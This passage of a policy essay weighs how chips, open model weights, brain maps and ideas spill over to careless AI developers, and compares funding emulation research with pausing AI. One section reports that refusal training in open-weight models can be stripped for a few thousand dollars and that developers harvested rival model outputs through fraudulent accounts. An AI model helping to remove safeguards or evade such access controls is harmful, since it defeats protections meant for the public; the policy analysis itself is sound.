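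Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the United States stopped chip smuggling, overseas rental and the sales it now permits of Nvidia's H200 chip, it would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027, instead of six times. So those channels would otherwise supply roughly half of the computing power available to Chinese firms that year.

Chips that somebody already has are harder to withdraw. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, issued guidance that exporters needed licences to sell chips to companies with Chinese parents, even if the chips were going to another country (BIS, 2026). But the guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using or servicing their existing chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced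 Computing Items* (2026).

The owner of rented chips can cut off a careless user by closing the account. A rule issued in November 2026 closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in other countries, according to Rhodium Group. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

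Anyone who gets the chips can use them for almost anything. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services behind America's advantage also help Chinese models spread.

These controls also sort buyers by nationality, which has little to do with how careful they are. A careless American company can buy chips that a careful Chinese laboratory can't. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule under which US officials consider some exports to China case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse. Sellers have to check who their customers are and guard against unauthorised remote use. Those checks could help officials find out who is using a chip, but officials would need much more information to judge whether the user's AI research is safe.

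### Trained models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse customers or cut them off. If it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download a copy and train it further, though they still need computers to run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly three trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 38 H100 chips, which cost about $76 an hour to rent at $2 each. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a small company easily can.

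A leading developer that keeps its weights private gains only a few months before somebody releases a comparable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release dates of major open-weight models with the dates when a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score. Several of the most important open models were two to six months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

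Epoch AI uses a different measure and gets an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons leave out models that companies use privately, so the lag behind the strongest existing models could be longer.

The lag also depends on how much the followers can learn from the leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce the models' abilities. If so, a company that keeps its weights secret can still pass on much of its model's ability by selling the outputs. Closing the fraudulent accounts doesn't recover the outputs already collected.

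The company's refusal to sell some answers may therefore matter too. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 was good at most things but weak at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers copied from its models would include few examples of such help. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag than Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability. That fits the explanation, but a difference of two or three months on separate measures is weak evidence.

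Once the weights are public, they can spread a long way before anyone notices. The House investigation looked at three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and that such models attract companies because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

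The committee worries mainly about Chinese influence, but its findings apply to any released model. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Even physical equipment is expensive to remove. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, even though its location was known. To remove a model, officials would first have to find the copies, and a careless user could keep one.

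### Removing dangerous abilities before release

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but a user who has the weights can retrain it to comply. The House committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from a leading open-weight model by Zhipu, another Chinese company, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

Moonshot tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from learning some of the dangerous material in the first place. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It then gave the model a test of exploiting real software flaws:

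| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a model that is very good at programming will probably learn a lot about hacking even if its training data contains no attacks. Users could also train the missing knowledge back in if they had suitable examples.

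Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it succeeded on this test, because its released model scored below DeepSeek's. But an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead, so the removals lowered the best score available to that attacker from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half as much as they lowered Moonshot's own score. The removals would have done more good if DeepSeek had made similar cuts.

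The same approach might work better for brain data, because less of it exists. A project that mapped a whole brain could publish its map of the hypothalamus, the part Byrnes most wants people to study, and hold back its map of the cortex. An outsider couldn't reconstruct the cortex from the hypothalamus, whereas a good programmer can work out an attack. But outsiders with suitable equipment could map a cortex themselves.

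### Brain maps

The owner of a brain map has the most control before publishing it. Neuroscientists usually publish their maps, and others have already reused them. Eon Systems, for example, used a published wiring diagram for its virtual fly instead of scanning a fly itself. Researchers from dozens of laboratories and many volunteers had helped correct the tracing of that diagram, and their collaboration would have been much harder to arrange in secret.

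A map is also easy to copy, even though it is expensive to make. A list of the 500 million synapses in the MICrONS dataset, giving each one's position, its size and the two neurons it joins, would take up about 50 gigabytes at 100 bytes per synapse. It would fit on a cheap memory stick. The original microscope images take up far more space, but an AI developer might not need them.

Neuroscientists could publish some of a brain map and share the most worrying parts only with approved researchers, as geneticists already do with some sensitive records. They would have to trust the recipients not to pass them on. It would be safer to keep the map on the owner's computers, let outsiders submit questions or programs, and check the results before releasing them. That would slow research, and the owner would need to know which results were dangerous.

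A brain map is much harder to use than a trained model, which works as soon as somebody loads it. That difficulty gives some protection if an outsider gets a map, but better AI could weaken the protection, and by then it would be too late to withdraw the map.

### Secrecy about ideas

A secret emulation project would have to protect ideas as well as files. Physicists tried this during the early work on nuclear fission. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish research on chain reactions, because Germany might use it to build a bomb. A French group published anyway, but in 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep secret the finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor.

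In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite in 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mostly from one plant in Norway. The Germans could have learned of their mistake from Fermi's result, so the secrecy probably delayed their reactor. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, partly because German officials also thought pure graphite would be too expensive.

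In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one. Spies inside the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, later supplied many of the details. The Soviet Union still did not test its first bomb until 1949, because it had to produce plutonium as well as learn how to make a bomb from it.

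Secrecy did much less to delay public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially Cocks's method in 1977, about four years after he found it.

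The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted about as long, but for a different reason. Anyone who knew how a bomb worked still had to build an industry to make one, whereas the cryptographers needed little more than mathematics. An emulation project's ideas could be as hard to use as the bomb designers' or as easy as the cryptographers'. The brain's learning algorithm might take years of expensive experiments to find, yet fit on a few pages. After a single leak, a rival with plenty of chips could try it within days, and the project could lose its lead.

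Employees who leave can leak a project's ideas, but a person, unlike an idea, can be in only one laboratory at a time. A careful project that hires a neuroscientist keeps that person away from careless companies for as long as they stay. If the project closes, a whole team with rare skills becomes available at once, and the companies that can pay them most may be the careless ones.

### What exclusion costs

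Closed projects are harder to check. Yue and colleagues could compare base models with their reward-trained versions only because developers had released both, and the experiments in *Countdown-Code* also depended on models that outsiders could train. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with a full account of its training data. Outsiders can measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro attacks software, but they can't tell from the weights what Moonshot removed.

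Excluding people from a resource also gives more power to those who already have it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives examples of organizations that benefit from owning their models. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium has released a national model along with its data and code. These examples are good arguments for leaving modest models unrestricted, but they don't show that everybody should be able to download the most capable ones, and a rule could treat the two differently.

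The concern about power is more serious for the strongest systems. If one company had the only emulations, nobody outside could easily stop it from using them as the obedient workforce that Shulman feared. Outside inspectors could reduce that danger without giving the emulations to everyone, but the inspectors would need real access, and each of them could then leak the emulations.

People who are shut out may also build their own supply. Rhodium Group estimates that with strict enforcement of export controls, the United States could have between five and 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030, depending mostly on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that they speed up that expansion. If the critics are right, the United States could delay China by a few years and then have no way to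 cut off its supply of chips.

When a resource stays under its owner's control, the owner might withdraw it for reasons unrelated to safety, which is a problem for those who depend on it. The House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. An American company that rented such a model from a Chinese supplier could suddenly lose access, while one that had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

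## What to speed up, what to hold back and in what order

Owners can rarely keep a shared input from careless users for more than a few years. Funders of the careful route should therefore expect some spillover and decide whether the programme is likely to do enough good to make up for it.

### A rule for comparing the risks

Suppose the reckless route will come first if nobody intervenes, with a risk of catastrophe *R*. A funder starts a programme to bring the careful route forward. One of two things can then happen:

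- The reckless route still comes first. Spillover has made it more dangerous, perhaps by leaving people less time to prepare, so the risk is now *R* + *d*.
- The careful route comes first. The total risk is *T*, which includes the second transition to other advanced AI.

If *s* is the chance that the programme makes the careful route come first, the overall risk is *sT* + (1 − *s*)(*R* + *d*). This is lower than *R* only if:

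*s* > *d* ÷ (*R* + *d* − *T*)

The rule applies only when *R* + *d* is greater than *T*. Otherwise the careful route is no safer than the reckless one, so there is no point in making it come first.

To take some invented numbers, let the reckless route carry a 30% risk and let spillover add three percentage points. The arrival of emulation carries a 5% risk, and the second transition carries a 10% risk if the world survives that. *T* is then 5% plus 10% of the remaining 95%, or 14.5%, and the programme has to meet this condition:

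*s* > 0.03 ÷ (0.30 + 0.03 − 0.145) ≈ 0.16

A programme with a 20% chance of putting emulation first would lower the risk from 30% to 29.3%. If that chance were 10%, the programme would raise the risk to 31.2%.

If the second transition instead carries a 25% risk, *T* rises to about 29% and the programme needs a 71% chance of success. So supporters of emulation have to be fairly confident that emulated people would handle later AI well, as Eth and Salamon expect.

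The rule treats a catastrophe next year and one in 50 years as equally bad, and leaves out what people lose by waiting. It also leaves out how rivals might respond to an emulation programme. They might spend more on the reckless route, which would both raise *d* and lower *s*. The rule also assumes that the careful route had no chance of coming first without the programme. If that chance was already 10%, the programme in the first example would have to raise it to about 25%.

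### Funding all of emulation research

The case for funding everything depends mostly on when general AI and the first human emulation are likely to arrive. Someone who expects general AI within ten years, and a human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest, can't reasonably give a programme a 16% chance of making emulation arrive first, but someone who expects AI in about 2050 might reasonably do so.

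People who think careless developers don't need the help would put *d* far below three points. At 0.1 points, with the other numbers from the first example, the programme would need only a 0.6% chance of success. But the evidence that brain research contributes little to AI comes with evidence that emulation will be late, so *s* could be tiny too. The answer depends on their ratio, and a small programme may not change either enough for anyone to measure.

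### Funding only the parts that help careful developers most

Byrnes hopes that a map of the brain's innate drives will help make AI kinder whoever builds it, so his case for making the map doesn't depend on winning a race. Such work can be worthwhile even if *s* is zero, provided it lowers the risk of the reckless route by more than spillover raises it. For instance, a map with a 20% chance of cutting that risk by one percentage point would cut it by 0.2 points on average, which would outweigh a 0.1-point increase from spillover.

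This plan works only if the developers who need the knowledge use it. Publishing is part of the plan because the funder wants one result to spread as widely as possible while others stay obscure. But a company in a hurry might ignore research on kindness if it didn't make its product more useful. Governance research has a similar weakness, since it helps only if somebody adopts the rules it proposes.

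A funder who wants emulation to come first can't rely on the separable parts alone, because someone still has to model the neurons, and that work causes spillover no matter who pays for it.

### Waiting until there is less to reveal

If an emulation project waited until another group had found the brain's most dangerous algorithms, it would have less left to reveal, as the essay against emulation research points out, but it would also have less time.

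In the first example, a programme with a 20% chance of success lowered the risk by 0.7 points. Suppose waiting cuts the spillover from three points to half a point but also reduces the programme's chance of success. If that chance falls to 10%, the programme lowers the risk by 1.1 points, so waiting is the better choice. If it falls to 5%, the programme lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, so waiting is the worse choice.

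A funder could use the delay to choose whom to scan, plan security and draft rules for treating emulated people well, without revealing to AI companies how a brain learns. Knowing when to end the delay is harder, because a company that had found a valuable algorithm would have good reason to keep quiet, and the funder might learn of it only when the resulting AI appeared.

### Starting early so that people take the danger seriously

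Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also contains an argument for the opposite policy, borrowed from Eric Drexler. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) sets out its steps in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*. A very dangerous technology calls for long, serious preparation. People will start preparing only when much of society takes the technology seriously, which will happen only when a large project to build it is under way. A project that starts early takes longer because it begins with worse tools, so starting sooner gives everyone more time to prepare.

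For example, a project that starts today might take 30 years. If people begin preparing five years in, they have 25 years to prepare. If the project instead starts in ten years, with better tools, it might take 22 years. The technology would then arrive two years later, but people who again began preparing five years in would have only 17 years.

Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning second-guessing. It means backing something for the reactions it will provoke instead of for its direct effects. In another example, a commenter in the *Superintelligence 27* discussion suggested speeding up robotics, which seemed fairly safe, because visible robots might make the public worry about AI. But the commenter also noted that more attention might attract small projects that care less about safety.

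Long arguments like Drexler's are fragile. His has five premises, and someone who was 80% sure of each, independently, should give all five only about a one in three chance. Experience with AI gives the premises mixed support. The huge effort to build AI did make many people take the danger seriously, including some of the builders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. But their request also means that the tools for slowing down aren't ready, even though AI development is very far along.

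Second-guessing also makes people harder to trust. Haggstrom fears that if everybody says whatever seems strategically best, nobody will know what anyone really thinks. Bostrom has similar doubts. A neuroscience funder who secretly hoped to alarm the public would find it hard to persuade people of anything later.

Haggstrom had a personal reason to care about this, because he had worked on projects aimed at artificial general intelligence. He defended that work by arguing that it put one more person worried about control into the field and might influence others, though he acknowledged that he might be deluding himself.

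### Pausing the reckless route first

A pause could help the careful route without speeding up any input it shares with the reckless one. If careless developers stopped for ten years, an emulation project would have ten more years to finish. The project's results could also contribute less to reckless AI during the pause, because other people wouldn't be allowed to build advanced AI with them.

One common objection to a pause is that chips would accumulate. If companies trained no larger models for two years while their computing power kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would end up with 13 times as much. They might then make two years of progress in a few months. *AI pause will likely backfire* lists such a jump as one of three ways a pause could increase risk. The others are that safety researchers would have only weaker models to test their ideas on, and that AI research would move underground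 or to countries with looser rules.

A developer may not be able to catch up so quickly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. The developer could jump to where it would have been without the pause, or it could resume from where it stopped at the old speed, so that a two-year pause delays everything by two years. The actual outcome is probably somewhere in between. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for similar cases and concluded that there were none. This is only modest evidence, because few other technologies depend as heavily as AI does on an input that would keep improving during a ban.

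Even a large jump after a pause might not cancel the pause's whole benefit. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates the claim that accumulated chips would make a pause harmful from the claim that they would make it less helpful. If developers pause for two years and later make up one of those years, everyone still gains a year.

In one mathematical model, the extra chips are even an advantage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a laboratory that pauses at one level of capability while its computing power keeps growing. The AI model it already has remains a hazard during the pause, but when the laboratory resumes, it gets through the later stages faster and spends less time exposed to the hazards of each. In the model, a pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later.

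This result assumes that the risk per month is proportional to the speed of progress. Going twice as fast then doubles the monthly risk but halves the number of months, so the total stays the same. If going twice as fast quadrupled the monthly risk, the total would double, and catching up quickly could do more harm than good. People who worry about accumulated chips seem to expect monthly risk to rise faster than speed, since faster change leaves less time to notice mistakes.

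Accumulated chips also make an agreement easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer six months behind the leader. If it broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it broke the agreement after everyone had complied for 24 months, it would need only about 5.7 months, leaving inspectors less than half as long to notice the breach and respond. If the leader paused alone, its follower would overtake it within 12 months.

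Governments could also limit the chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a ban that covers computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms as well as advanced AI. Such a ban would prevent most of the build-up but require far more control over industry and science.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares three ways to pause AI development. The first, which he finds relatively attractive, is for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt military projects or never end. An international ban could cover military projects if inspectors could verify compliance. But a tightly enforced ban would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, so it might become permanent,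 and the enforcement could lead towards tyranny.

The memo that estimated what an emulation would cost to run finds its best case for emulation under a global moratorium. Developers would stop at a level of AI that could help build emulations, and emulated people would then help make the next step safer. The memo assumes this would take about 12 months. Spending $100 million beforehand would save about 0.3 months, or nine days, which matters only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. The author puts the chance of that at 0.3% and makes three more guesses:

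- a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle;
- a 10% chance, if so, that world politics would permit a moratorium;
- a reduction in risk of ten percentage points if the emulations arrive in time.

Multiplying these gives a benefit of about three in a million:

0.003 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.000003

The memo also estimates that the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. If a year of delay lowers the risk by more than about 0.11 percentage points, losing that day does more harm than the emulations do good. The essay against emulation research estimates that a year of delay lowers the risk by more than 0.05 points, so on these guesses the programme could easily be harmful. A funder could avoid some of this harm by waiting until a moratorium had begun, though brain data collected during it would still exist when it ended.

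### Whether anyone can choose the order

Nielsen questions whether people can reliably tell which technologies will reduce risk. Vaccines look protective, but a country could withhold one from its enemies and then release the disease. Bostrom has warned against kinds of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate, while others regard geoengineering as a defence against climate change. In 2002 Bostrom recommended surveillance to reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

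Aircraft safety and fire-resistant building materials are easier to judge because people have seen their effects. But differential technological development is meant to guide choices about new technologies with distant effects, and people are most likely to get those choices wrong. For example, a brain-mapping project could fail to produce an emulation and still supply a learning algorithm that nobody had thought to look for.

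Dealing with problems as they appear, instead of making long-range plans, is sensible if people can correct their mistakes, but it works less well for a published algorithm, which nobody can take back. Von Neumann favored this approach in the essay that Nielsen quotes, recommending "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought most first guesses about technology's effects were wrong.

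Also, nobody controls the order in which research is done. If a charity delays a neuroscience project, a company or government may fund it instead. And each funder may think its own contribution to spillover is too small to matter, even if their combined contributions bring the reckless route forward by years.

Markets won't solve this by themselves. Nielsen gives the example of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed within a year, sales never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Customers had reason to avoid the Comet because passengers bore the risk and could see it. But if a rival misuses an emulation company's discoveries, the harm may fall on people who bought nothing from either company, so customers have little reason to punish the emulation company for publishing them.

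But people have more influence than these objections suggest. Nielsen thinks Bostrom's 2002 paper dismisses bans too quickly. House locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a direct ban, by making them expensive to develop. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the United States has used that monopoly to restrict what China can buy.

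The order in which technologies arrive can also matter a great deal. A missile shield might have very different effects if it were built before many countries had long-range missiles. Nielsen therefore wants people to review each judgement regularly and get independent opinions from varied sources, but the essay on wise optimism still closes by advising them to work on differential technology development. An emulation funder could follow this advice by paying for research in stages and deciding in advance which results would be dangerous enough to end the programme.

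### What people now alive lose by waiting

The decision rule counts only the risk of catastrophe, so it assigns no harm to delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper also counts the deaths that happen during a delay, about 170,000 a day. It considers only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

On average, these people have about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would therefore increase their life expectancy if the chance of its killing everyone, *x*, met this condition:

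(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any *x* below about 97%. But this compares launching now with never launching. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, it may be better to wait until another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than the year's ordinary deaths cost. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's basic formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
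|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Counting this way weakens the case for emulation. In the first example of the decision rule, the careful route had a total risk of 14.5%, against 30% for the reckless one. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, more people now alive would survive to benefit from the careful route only if it delivered advanced AI less than about eight years after the reckless one. If it took 20 years longer, about 52% would survive to benefit, compared with 70% on the reckless route. Spillover also looks less bad when counted this way, because earlier AI saves some lives if it turns out well.

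Bostrom would rather delay near the end, because he expects safety research to speed up suddenly once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to pause for months or a few years before using it fully. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* favours earlier pauses because its comparison counts exposure to a dangerous model, while Bostrom gives more weight to what researchers could learn from one. His plan also requires a developer to still be able to stop at the most valuable moment, with competitors close behind.

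The case for speed weakens if people can live much longer without superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27* points out that even someone who cares only about people alive today should become cautious again once other technologies offer a reasonable chance of very long life. Bostrom's calculations support this, though the recommended pauses don't always get much longer, partly because he assumes that people value distant years less.

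Counting future generations makes a bigger difference. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AI against the danger of other catastrophes. If those catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research cuts an initial 50% AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, instead of the 9.4 in Bostrom's table. At that point, another year of research would no longer improve humanity's chances by more than the other catastrophes reduce them. Even so, Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

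In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects strongly to Bostrom's paper. He cares about future generations and thinks many other people do too. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does test the effect of people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and it lengthens the best wait somewhat. But he based the strength of that reluctance on studies of health choices, which didn't test whether people would risk everyone else's life as well.

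Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A vote wouldn't remove the conflicts of interest that Bostrom describes. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people do.

Bostrom presents *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as only part of his view. In a preface to the forum version, he says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that for later work that might never get done. A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently his, adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this part first, because people already racing to build superintelligence may use it to justify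 going faster.
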